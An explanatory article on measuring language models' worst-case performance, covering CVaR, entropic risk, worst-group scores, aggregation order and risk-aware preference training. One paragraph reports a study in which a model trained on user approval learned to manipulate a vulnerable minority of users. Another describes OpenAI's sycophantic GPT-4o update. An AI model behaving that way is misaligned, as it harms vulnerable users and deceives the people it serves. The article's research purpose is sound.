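# Measuring how language models perform on their hardest prompts and against their hardest opponents

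## How an average score can hide failures

Tail-risk evaluation measures how a language model performs on its worst cases, while most tests measure its average performance. A language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in reply, such as the ones behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Developers usually sum up its quality in one number, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly or the share of comparisons it wins against a rival model. That number averages over hundreds or thousands of cases, so two models can have the same score even if one does much worse than the other on its worst cases. In statistics, the "tail" is the far end of a distribution. Here it means the bad end, for example the quarter of the test questions with the lowest scores.

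### Policies, prompts, opponents and judges

A prompt is the text that a user sends to the model. The model gives every possible response some probability, and the chatbot draws one response at random according to those probabilities. Someone who asks the same question twice may get a good answer and then a bad one. Researchers call a model seen in this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward) that means a rule for choosing actions.

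Some prompts, such as a request for a letter of complaint, have no answer key, so evaluators compare the response with another one. They send the same prompt to the policy and to a second model, the opponent, and a judge picks the better response. The judge can be a person, but evaluators often use another language model because it costs less. The policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. With 130 wins, 20 ties and 50 losses, the win rate is (130 + 10) / 200, or 70%.

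Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, write the same quantity as an average of averages:

win rate = E_x E_y E_y′ [ P(the judge prefers y to y′, given x) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response to it and y′ is the opponent's. Each E is an average that gives common prompts and responses more weight than rare ones. A win rate of 70% therefore means little unless the reader knows which prompts, opponent and judge were used.

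Comparing every model with every other takes many verdicts. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used 173,250 from each judge to compare all pairs among 22 models on 750 prompts. Popular test sets such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard need fewer because they compare every model with one fixed opponent.

The word "opponent" means different things in preference tests and in games. In a preference test, neither model sees what the other wrote, so a stronger opponent lowers the policy's win rate without changing its answers. In a game, the opponent's moves change the situation the policy faces next. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles and persuasion. Their poker matches ran in blocks of 100 hands, and each model received the full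 record of the earlier hands, including its opponent's cards, so that it could adapt to the other's habits. The rules of the game determined who won, so the scoring needed no judge. An opponent that discovers a weakness in such a match can keep exploiting it, which cannot happen when two models only answer the same prompt.

### Where performance varies

A policy's results vary from prompt to prompt, from opponent to opponent, and from one run to the next on the same prompt.

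Prompts can differ greatly in how many models fail on them. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports how 34 models answered the same medical questions. More than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions, and 33 made one on the worst question. An average also depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) divided the questions of common benchmarks into groups that a model handles alike, then removed some questions from the groups that took up too much of the test. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions.

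The choice of opponent also matters. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in their set, as the fixed opponent, it beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which of the other models was better. Judges can also be inconsistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested for cycles in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, inconsistent preferences of this type appeared on 4% to 8% of prompts, depending on which three models were compared, and with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo they appeared on more than 20%. Averaging over all prompts removed the outright cycles, but the ranking of the models still changed with the opponent.

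Variation between runs comes from the random draw of a response. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates it from variation between questions with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between repeated answers to one question

An evaluator who averages over prompts, opponents and runs all at once keeps the count of the failures and loses their location.

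### Two policies that both win 70%

Suppose we test two policies, A and B, on eight prompts each against the same opponent. We sample many responses to every prompt, so each prompt has its own win rate.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Policy B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 70% |

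The two policies' results also have the same variance. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both. For A, all of it comes from differences between repeated runs of the same prompt. For B, 0.12 comes from differences between prompts and 0.09 from differences between runs. An evaluator who repeatedly draws one of the eight prompts at random, runs it once and records only the result can't distinguish A from B, however long the test goes on. The difference appears when the evaluator records the results for each prompt separately.

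Which one should a user choose? Suppose that a win means an acceptable answer and a loss an unacceptable one. (In real preference tests this need not hold, since a good answer can lose to a better one.)

A casual user who wants recipes or help with an email loses a few seconds on a bad answer. If this user's requests resemble the eight prompts, seven in ten first answers will be acceptable under either policy. If they all resemble the first six, B is better. Across all eight prompts, A is better for a user who can retry. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, on every prompt under A, but it averages 85% under B because it is only 41% on prompts 7 and 8. B is better for an unattended program that has to get the same step right five times in a row, which happens 44% of the time under B and 17% under A.

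Such reversals are common among real models. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave more than twenty models several wordings of each question. They compared 118 pairs of models whose average success rates differed by at most two percentage points. In 53% of these pairs, one model scored higher when it had to succeed on only one of five wordings, and the other scored higher when it had to succeed on all five.

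Both policies fail three times in ten, so neither is fit for a hospital to use without a doctor's check. The choice between them depends on what prompts 7 and 8 are about. If they describe emergencies, where a failure does ten times as much harm as elsewhere, the average harm per request is 0.98 under A and 2.33 under B, counting an ordinary failure as 1. In a ward where half of the cases resemble prompts 7 and 8, B's success rate also falls to 50%, while A's stays at 70%. A hospital that knows only the two averages, and cannot rule out that B fails mostly on emergencies, has good reason to prefer A.

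The answer changes if the hospital has the results for each prompt and its staff can recognise the two bad kinds of case. They can then send those cases straight to a doctor and use B for the rest, where it succeeds 90% of the time against A's 70%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point about agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Two agents can have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same known tasks and the other fails without a pattern. Predictable failure is easier to manage, but only for someone who knows where it occurs.

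### When the mean is the right number

Zhang and Ranganath make the formal case for the mean. In their account, a policy's score, if based only on preference data, should rise when the judge becomes more likely to prefer the policy's response, and should weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only the win rate, or a variant that rescales the judge's probabilities before averaging, meets both requirements. A score based only on the worst prompts fails the second because it gives those prompts more weight than their frequency warrants.

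That objection is sound when errors are numerous, small, independent and easy to fix. Someone who uses either policy for a thousand unrelated requests drawn at random from the eight prompts can expect about 700 acceptable answers, give or take 30. The total harm is roughly the number of failures times the harm from one, and it hardly matters which prompts they occur on. Tail scores are also harder to estimate, because they rest on a small part of the test results.

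The argument is unconvincing when one failure can outweigh many successes. A weighted mean can allow for this, as the emergency calculation did, but only if the evaluator knows in advance which failures are serious and how serious they are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average. They also argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on how closely people supervise it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

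People who check a model's advice can miss the failures that a high average score hides. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) discusses a study in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics, where a model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. The paper argues that this high average obscured harm in the remaining cases, and that the clinicians who received the advice did not reliably catch the failures.

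Even a model that sometimes fails badly needs to be compared with the alternative. In the medical benchmark of *First, do NOHARM* (2025), models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and most of these errors were omissions of something the patient needed. Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. A hospital with no doctor to spare might reasonably accept a model that a well-staffed hospital would reject.

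The mean is also misleading when failures always affect the same people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model to earn approval from simulated users in therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If such a model harmed all of those users and no one else, 98% of users would still get good treatment, and a test on average users would find little wrong. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training can produce this pattern, but not how often it arises in real products.

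OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release that went wrong despite good overall scores. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT to a version that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, results on the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. Averaging only partly explains this failure, because OpenAI had no pre-launch test for this eagerness to please, which researchers call sycophancy. A finer breakdown of the scores therefore could not have revealed it.

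### What different studies can reveal

Studies of the tail differ mainly in what the researchers vary. Some fix a list of opponents and sort the prompts into groups. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) uses eight opponents and four groups of prompts. It objects to mean win rates because they rate policies like A and B as equal. Instead, it scores each policy by its average on the worst share of prompts, a measure known as CVaR. A study of this design can show which groups of prompts a policy handles badly, but it covers only the opponents and prompts that the researchers thought to include.

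Other researchers train an opponent to beat the policy, or search for prompts that make it fail. They can find weaknesses that nobody had listed, but a successful attack does not measure how often ordinary users would run into the same problem. Researchers can also reword a request while keeping its meaning, to check whether the model's success depended on the phrasing.

Repeating one prompt many times reveals failures too rare to appear in a handful of runs. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), two models answered 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench 5 times each and then, in a separate test, 150 times each. The overall failure rate barely changed, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554 for one model and from 84 to 290 for the other. A popular chatbot still handles far more requests than any test contains,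 so forecasting studies try to estimate from test results how bad the worst failures will be at that scale.

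## The measures and how they are calculated

All of these studies need to measure how badly a policy does on its worst cases. Most of the measures come from finance, where banks and regulators have to estimate what a portfolio could lose in a bad year. They differ in how many of the worst cases they cover and how heavily they weight them, so a model that looks better on one measure can look worse on another.

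In the earlier example, policy A wins 70% of its comparisons on each of eight prompts, while policy B wins 90% on six prompts and 10% on the other two. In the formulas below, X is a policy's win rate, written as a fraction, on a prompt drawn at random from the eight, and a higher X is better. E[X] is the average of X, and P stands for a share of the prompts.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
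| Mean | E[X] | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | lowest X | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Quantile at 0.25 | lowest x with P(X ≤ x) ≥ 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| CVaR at 0.25 | average X over the worst quarter | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Entropic risk at τ = 10 | −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τX)] | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Worst-group score (1–6, 7–8) | lowest group average | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Robustness ratio | CVaR / mean | 1 | 0.14 |
| Tail drop | mean − CVaR | 0 points | 60 points |

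The table takes the win rates as exact, though in practice they are estimates.

### Minimum, quantile and CVaR

The minimum is the score on the single worst prompt. It has no settings to choose, and it suits cases in which one failure is intolerable, but it depends on the size of the test. Suppose a policy fails completely on 1% of the prompts that users might send. A test of 10 random prompts has about a 10% chance of including one of them, a test of 100 has a 63% chance, and a test of 500 has a 99% chance. The same policy would probably have a good minimum on the smallest test and a minimum of zero on the largest. Adding prompts can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so minima from tests of different sizes are not comparable.

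The quantile marks the edge of the tail. In finance its name is value at risk, or VaR:

VaR_α(X) = min { x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ α }

B scores 0.10 or less on a quarter of the prompts, so its quantile at 0.25 is 0.10. At 0.26 it jumps to 0.90. The quantile also doesn't reflect how far scores fall below it. If B's win rate on prompt 7 fell from 0.10 to zero, the quantile at 0.25 would still be 0.10.

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, averages everything in the tail:

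CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(X) du

The integral adds up the quantiles from the worst to level α, and dividing by α turns the total into an average. For B at α = 0.25, the tail consists of prompts 7 and 8, so CVaR is 0.10. It would fall to 0.05 if the score on prompt 7 dropped to zero. As α grows, prompts with higher scores enter the tail, so B's CVaR rises to 0.50 at α = 0.5 and reaches the mean, 0.70, at α = 1.

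CVaR is an average, so two policies can have the same CVaR even if their results within the tail differ. A policy that wins 20% of the time on prompt 7 and never wins on prompt 8 has the same CVaR at 0.25 as B.

CVaR also gives no information beyond the mean when the failure rate is below α, as *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out. Suppose a policy gets a perfect score of 1 in 95% of cases and its mean is 0.97. The worst quarter of cases then contains every imperfect one, along with many perfect ones, and CVaR is 1 − 0.03/0.25, or 0.88. As long as fewer than a quarter of cases are imperfect, any change in the mean changes CVaR by four times as much, so both measures rank such policies in the same order. To measure how bad the failures are, an evaluator has to choose an α smaller than the failure rate.

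### When the tail ends partway through a prompt

A quarter of eight prompts is two prompts, but 30% of eight is 2.4. CVaR then counts the two worst prompts in full and the next one at 40% of its weight:

CVaR at 0.3 for B = (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) / 2.4 = 0.233

Horwitz and colleagues report CVaR at 0.125 on sets of 100 prompts, so the tail contains 12.5 prompts. In *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist show that CVaR is, in general, a weighted average of the quantile and the average of the outcomes beyond it. For B at 0.3, the quantile is 0.90 and has a weight of one sixth, while the average beyond it is 0.10 and has a weight of five sixths.

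Two shortcuts give different answers. An evaluator who rounds down to two prompts gets 0.10. One who averages every score at or below the quantile gets 0.70, because the quantile at 0.3 is 0.90 and all eight prompts score 0.90 or less, so the average covers the whole test instead of just the tail. *SHARP* (2026), a method for comparing the social harms of language models, gives this second definition of CVaR, a plain average of everything at or past the quantile. This makes little difference when few prompts share a score, but it can be badly wrong for win rates based on a handful of comparisons, where many prompts tie.

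Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* that without ties, the rounding error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of test cases, and disappears when the cut-off falls on a whole case.

A second formula for CVaR handles the boundary automatically. It comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000). For scores it reads:

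CVaR_α(X) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − X, 0)] }

Here η is a trial threshold. The formula subtracts from η the average amount by which prompts fall short of it, divided by α. Raising η by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and the subtracted term by P(X < η)/α times that amount. The total therefore rises until the share of prompts below η reaches α, which happens at the quantile.

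For B at α = 0.3, only prompts 7 and 8 score below η when η is between 0.1 and 0.9. The expression is then η − (0.25/0.3)(η − 0.1), which rises to 0.233 at η = 0.9. Above 0.9, every prompt scores below η and the expression decreases, so the maximum is 0.233, as before.

Rockafellar and Uryasev developed their technique for choosing investments, and it finds the quantile and optimises CVaR in one calculation. Their *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) extends the theory to finite samples, which is what a test with a fixed number of prompts produces. The formula is also convenient when results arrive one at a time, because once η is fixed, the rest is an ordinary average over cases and the results don't have to be sorted first. Chen and colleagues use this to keep the CVaR of a language model's toxicity below a set limit while the inputs change, adjusting both η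 and a control setting after each response.

### Entropic risk

Entropic risk has no cut-off. It includes every prompt but gives bad ones exponentially more weight:

Ent_τ(X) = −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τX)]

For B at τ = 10, the average inside the logarithm is ¼ × exp(−1) + ¾ × exp(−9), or about 0.092. Prompts 7 and 8 account for 99.9% of it. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −10 gives 0.24.

The parameter τ sets how heavily low scores count. Entropic risk is close to the mean minus τ/2 times the variance when τ is small, and it approaches the minimum as τ grows. B's value is 0.63 at τ = 1, 0.37 at τ = 5 and 0.11 at τ = 100. These values are harder to explain than CVaR because none is the average over an identifiable group of prompts.

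The results also depend on the unit of the scores. If an evaluator writes B's win rates as 90 and 10 instead of 0.9 and 0.1 and keeps τ = 10, the result is 10.1%, almost the minimum. A published τ therefore means little without the scale of the scores.

CVaR and entropic risk are both averages under a pessimistic change in the mix of prompts. CVaR is the lowest average an adversary could produce by reweighting the prompts, if no prompt's weight may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. For entropic risk, the adversary may choose any weights but incurs a penalty for moving away from the original mix, and a larger τ makes the penalty smaller. Both measures are therefore useful to a developer who does not know exactly what users will ask. In an example by Horwitz and colleagues, the most dangerous category of prompt makes up 5% of the training data but 20% of the prompts the model receives in use.

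Tail measures still depend on the original mix of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines a tail by the model, the performance metric and the distribution of inputs together. In the hospital ward where half of the cases resemble prompts 7 and 8, B's CVaR at 0.5 is 0.10, compared with 0.50 on the original test.

### Worst-group score

For a worst-group score, the evaluator sorts the prompts into groups in advance, averages the scores within each group and reports the lowest average. If prompts 1 to 6 form one group and prompts 7 and 8 another, B scores 0.10. If the groups are instead prompts 1, 2, 3 and 7 and prompts 4, 5, 6 and 8, each contains one prompt on which B does badly, and both averages are 0.70. The worst-group score then no longer shows the failure. CVaR still would, because the worst prompts are selected by their scores alone.

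Because groups have names, a hospital that sees a low average on questions about drug doses knows to keep those questions away from the model, whereas a low CVaR shows only that the model does badly on some prompts. A strict worst-group score gives a group of five prompts as much influence as a group of five hundred. Horwitz and colleagues describe a softer version that applies the entropic formula to the group averages, weighted by how common each group is. As its parameter grows, the result approaches the worst group's score.

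### Ratio and drop

The robustness ratio and the tail drop compare the tail with the mean, so they measure how even a policy's performance is. Readers can easily mistake this for how good the performance is. Three more policies show the problem.

| Policy | Prompts 1–6 | Prompts 7–8 | Mean | CVaR at 0.25 | Ratio | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 0.14 | 60 points |
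| C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0 points |
| D | 95% | 60% | 86% | 60% | 0.70 | 26 points |
| E | 20% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 0 | 15 points |

D beats C by at least 40 points on every prompt, but C has the better ratio and the smaller drop because it does equally poorly on all of them. E never wins on prompts 7 and 8, yet it also has a smaller drop than D because its mean is 15%, so its drop cannot exceed 15 points.

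Horwitz and colleagues had the second problem with their own models. On safety, the policies with the highest means had the largest drops, so the researchers used the ratio to compare policies. The ratio removes the penalty for a high mean but still favours C over D. Reporting the mean and CVaR side by side is safer, because readers can calculate the ratio and the drop from those two numbers but can't recover either number from the ratio alone.

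### Conflicting conventions

Papers define the level α differently. Some use it for the share of cases in the tail, as in the formulas above, and others use it for the share outside the tail. In SHARP, α = 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of prompts, and Chen and colleagues use β = 0.95 in the same way. For B, "CVaR at 0.95" is 0.10 if the tail is the worst 5% of prompts and 0.69 if it is the worst 95%.

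The second is direction. Finance usually works with losses, where high numbers are bad and the tail lies at the top. If the loss is 1 − X, the two versions are related by

CVaR of the loss, worst share α = 1 − CVaR_α(X)

so B's worst quarter has an average loss of 0.90. An evaluator who puts losses into the formula for scores averages the best cases by mistake. With B the mistake would be hard to notice, because the average loss on its best quarter is 0.10, the same number as its true CVaR.

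How to read the ratio of the tail average to the mean also depends on whether high scores are good or bad. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of text from a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 2,000 prompts. The mean was 0.0027 and the average over the worst tenth was 0.0206, or 7.6 times the mean. A higher ratio is worse here because higher scores mean more toxic text.

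Even a single paper can mix conventions. Horwitz and colleagues first define CVaR as an average of low scores, with α as the size of the tail, and later give a formula that averages high values and divides by 1 − α. CVaR is also called "expected shortfall", and Rockafellar and Uryasev list "mean excess loss", "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" as other names. Checking which cases a paper averaged is the reliable way to tell what it measured.

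### Coherent and convex risk measures

With so many possible measures, it helps to have rules that a sensible one should obey. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four rules and called the measures that satisfy them coherent. According to Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, this work began the modern theory of risk measures. The original rules concern financial risk, where a lower number is better. For a measure S of scores, where higher is better, they become the following.

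**Monotonicity** requires that if X ≥ Y on every prompt, then S(X) ≥ S(Y), so a policy that does at least as well everywhere must not rank lower. The mean minus the standard deviation, a popular formula, breaks this rule. A policy that wins 10% on every prompt scores 0.10. One that wins 10% on seven prompts and 90% on the eighth is better, but it has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.26, so it scores −0.06. The ratio and the drop also break the rule, as the example of C and D showed.

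**Translation invariance** requires that S(X + c) = S(X) + c. If every score rises by ten points, the measure must also rise by ten points. The ratio fails again, because ten extra points on every prompt would move B's ratio from 0.14 to 0.25.

**Positive homogeneity** requires that S(λX) = λS(X) for any λ > 0, so changing the unit of the scores only rescales the result. Entropic risk fails this test. If all of B's scores double and τ stays at 10, the result is 0.34 instead of 0.48, which is twice the original value.

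**Superadditivity** requires that S(X + Y) ≥ S(X) + S(Y). For losses the inequality is reversed and the property is called subadditivity. In finance, it means that merging two portfolios must not create risk that neither had. Together with the previous rule, superadditivity means that if two sets of scores are averaged, S of the result must be at least the average of S for the two sets.

The quantile breaks this last rule. Suppose a policy plays two opponents on eight prompts. It always loses to the first opponent on prompt 1 and to the second on prompt 2, and wins everything else. The quantile at 0.25 is the second-lowest of the eight scores, so it is 1 against each opponent. After averaging over the opponents, prompts 1 and 2 both score 0.5, and the quantile falls to 0.5. CVaR at 0.25 is 0.5 both against each opponent and after averaging, so it reflects both failures even before averaging.

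CVaR satisfies all four rules, as do the minimum and the worst-group score. Entropic risk satisfies only the first two. Doubling B's scores is the same as adding them to themselves, so the result of 0.34, against 0.48 for the two parts, breaks superadditivity as well as homogeneity. Entropic risk does belong to a wider class, the convex risk measures, which Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied formalised in 2002. They kept monotonicity and translation invariance and replaced the other two rules with one about mixtures, which for scores reads

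S(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λS(X) + (1 − λ)S(Y), for λ between 0 and 1

This still excludes the quantile. It drops homogeneity, the requirement that risk grow in strict proportion to size. That requirement is doubtful in finance because a very large holding can be disproportionately hard to sell. Win rates always lie between 0 and 1, so for them homogeneity is mostly a matter of units, and dropping it matters little if everyone states the scale.

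Horwitz and colleagues build their training method on convex measures, but two conditions in their printed definition conflict. One condition requires the measure to fall when outcomes improve, and the other requires it to rise when a constant is added to every outcome. No measure can do both, so a reader has to choose one direction and change the other condition to match.

The axioms help rule out bad measures, but they aren't enough to choose among the rest, because the ordinary mean and CVaR at every α are all coherent.

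### The order of aggregation

When a test has several prompts, opponents and runs, the evaluator has to decide what to average before looking for the tail, and that choice can hide the tail. In this example, a policy faces two opponents on two prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against opponent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Against opponent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over opponents | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

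If the evaluator averages over opponents first, both prompts score 0.5, so CVaR is 0.5 at every α, the ratio is 1 and no tail appears. If the evaluator first takes the worst prompt for each opponent, the score is 0, because the policy always loses to each opponent on one of the two prompts.

Because CVaR is superadditive, CVaR after pooling the opponents is at least as high as the average of the separate CVaRs. Pooling can therefore make a policy look more robust than it is against the individual opponents, but never less robust.

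Horwitz and colleagues pool eight opponents before they take the tail. Two of these were so weak that every policy beat them on nearly every prompt, so a policy that lost to the other six on some prompt would still score about 0.25 on it. The paper also gives the ratio for each opponent separately, which shows the effect of pooling. The ratio is close to 1 for every policy against the weakest opponents and mostly between 0.4 and 0.8 against the harder ones.

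Pooling is defensible when the opponents are used only to measure how good the answers are. A user who sees one answer does not care which rival would have written a better one, so a pooled win rate is a fair summary of the answer's quality. Pooling is wrong for a company deciding whether to replace opponent 1 with the new policy, because the company needs the result against that opponent, which is in the first row of the table. It is also wrong when someone hostile can choose the opponent.

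When a developer wants protection against both bad groups of prompts and bad opponents, the order of the two steps is a modelling choice, as Horwitz and colleagues explain. The order can matter even if one of the steps is an ordinary average, although they say it does not. If the two prompts in the table above are replaced by two groups, averaging each group's score over opponents and then taking the worst group gives 0.5, while taking the worst group's score against each opponent and then averaging gives 0.

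If the aim is to find bad prompts, an evaluator needs to average the repeated runs of each prompt before computing CVaR. If each run is instead listed separately as a one for a win or a zero for a loss, the worst quarter consists entirely of losses for both A and B, so CVaR at 0.25 is 0 for both and doesn't show the difference between them. Averaging also removes the variation between runs, which other measures, such as worst-at-k and pass^k, are designed to keep.

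### Ranking models without choosing a tail size

Any ranking by CVaR depends on α. Policy F, which wins 60% on every prompt, shows how much.

| CVaR at α = | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

F is better than B for any α below two thirds and worse for any α above it. A is at least as good as B at every α, so ranking A and B doesn't require choosing an α.

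If one policy's CVaR is at least as high as another's at every α from 0 to 1, economists say that it has second-order stochastic dominance over the other. Everyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk will then prefer the dominant policy, however strongly they dislike it. CVaR at α = 1 is the mean, so a dominant policy cannot have a lower mean.

First-order dominance is stricter and compares quantiles instead. A does not first-order dominate B. B's quantiles are higher than A's at every level above 0.25, so someone who enjoys risk could reasonably choose B.

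Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, applied these ideas to comparing language models. The curves of real models often cross, as those of B and F do, so they needed a way to rank models when neither dominates. For each pair, they plot α times CVaR for both models, square the gap between the curves, and calculate what share of the total squared gap comes from the region where the second model is ahead. This share, called the violation ratio, is 0 if the first model dominates and 1 if the second does. They rank each model by its average violation ratio against all the others.

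The violation ratio for F against B is 0.24, so F ranks above B even though F's mean is ten points lower. The method does not require the evaluator to choose one α, but it applies a fixed weighting to all of them. A user who cares mainly about the average could fairly object to this ranking.

Their first experiment covered 12 models on 5,000 instructions. They scored each response by combining eight automatic metrics that compared it with a reference answer. They then compared the dominance rankings with mean win rate, which leaderboards such as HELM used at the time. Mean win rate counts how often a model scores higher than the others, but not by how much. It ranked Flan-T5, an older Google model, sixth, while the dominance rankings placed it close to last.

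This is good evidence against counting wins, because a model can win many comparisons narrowly and lose the rest badly. It is weaker evidence that the tail in particular matters, because Flan-T5 also placed near the bottom of the first-order ranking, which uses the whole distribution and gives the tail no extra weight. As a further check, ChatGPT scored the responses as a stand-in for human judges. Its ranking agreed with the second-order ranking at 0.7 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, but did not match the ranking by mean win rate.

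The second experiment measured toxicity. Five open models each completed about 20,000 prompts, half of them toxic, ten times each. First-order and second-order dominance, which weight the tail differently, gave the same ranking on the combined set, with MPT-30B least toxic and Llama 2 70B most toxic. The choice of text to score had more effect on the ranking. Falcon 40B came fourth of five when only its completions were scored, and second when the prompt and completion were scored together.

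All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date, but the tail average is still used. SHARP uses CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts as its main measure for comparing models on safety. Zhou applies Nitsure and colleagues' average over the worst tenth to newer models on the same collection of toxic prompts, but cautions that it measures the size of a tail and not its shape. Two models can have the same mean and the same tail average while one of them produces rarer and far more extreme outputs.

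## Tests with a fixed set of opponents and groups of prompts

Horwitz and colleagues ran their test on small language models, some of which they had trained on a tail measure. Their experiments therefore also bear on whether a developer has to give up average quality to improve the worst cases. They conclude that a developer does not, and call the result "robustness without a performance tax", but their data support a weaker conclusion.

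### Preference training as a game

Most chatbots are trained partly on preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each response a single score, and the chatbot learns to write responses that score well. A single score cannot represent cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

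In 2024, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a method without this limit, Nash learning from human feedback. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its response. The ideal solution is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. In practice, a penalty of strength β also keeps the policy close to the model it started from. The two payoffs add to 1, so both players end up with the same policy. The developer therefore needs to train only one model, which plays against itself.

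At this solution, the probability of a response y is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(W(y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model and W(y) is the average win rate of y against the responses that π itself produces.

Horwitz and colleagues replace the average in W with CVaR or entropic risk. Suppose one response wins 70% of the time against every rival response, while another wins 90% of the time against three quarters of them and 10% against the rest. Both average 0.7, so ordinary training raises their probabilities by the same factor. With CVaR at 0.25, W is 0.7 for the first response and 0.1 for the second. At β = 0.2, training then multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second's by exp(0.6 / 0.2), or about 20.

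With a risk measure, the two players' risk-adjusted payoffs no longer add up to a constant. The researchers prove that the game is still symmetric, in that both players reach the same policy, if the measure is translation-invariant, as CVaR and entropic risk are. One model playing against itself is therefore still enough.

In the training runs with a risk measure, the policy produced eight rival responses for each prompt, so CVaR at 0.25 is the average of the two worst results and CVaR at 0.125 is the worst one. The tail in training therefore consists of rival responses to a single prompt, unlike the final test, where it consists of prompts on which the policy does badly. The paper describes a version that applies the risk measure to prompts, but the main experiments do not use it. Any improvement on the worst prompts therefore has to come indirectly, perhaps because the policy learns to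 avoid answers that some rivals beat easily.

### The opponents, the prompts and the scoring

All the policies started from Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, after some training on general instructions. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses with labels for which one is more helpful and how harmful each one is. The researchers set aside four groups of prompts, or strata, for testing:

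- **Random:** 100 prompts drawn without regard to type.
- **Conflict:** 100 prompts on which the preference label and the safety label disagree.
- **Severe:** 100 prompts from the highest of three levels of harm.
- **Mild:** 136 prompts from the lowest level of harm.

Five of the eight opponents were the starting model at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. If one word is twice as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 2^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. That is 1,024 times as likely at T = 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and only 1.26 times as likely at T = 3, where its text is close to gibberish. The other three opponents were separate small chat models: SmolLM2 and two versions of Qwen, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

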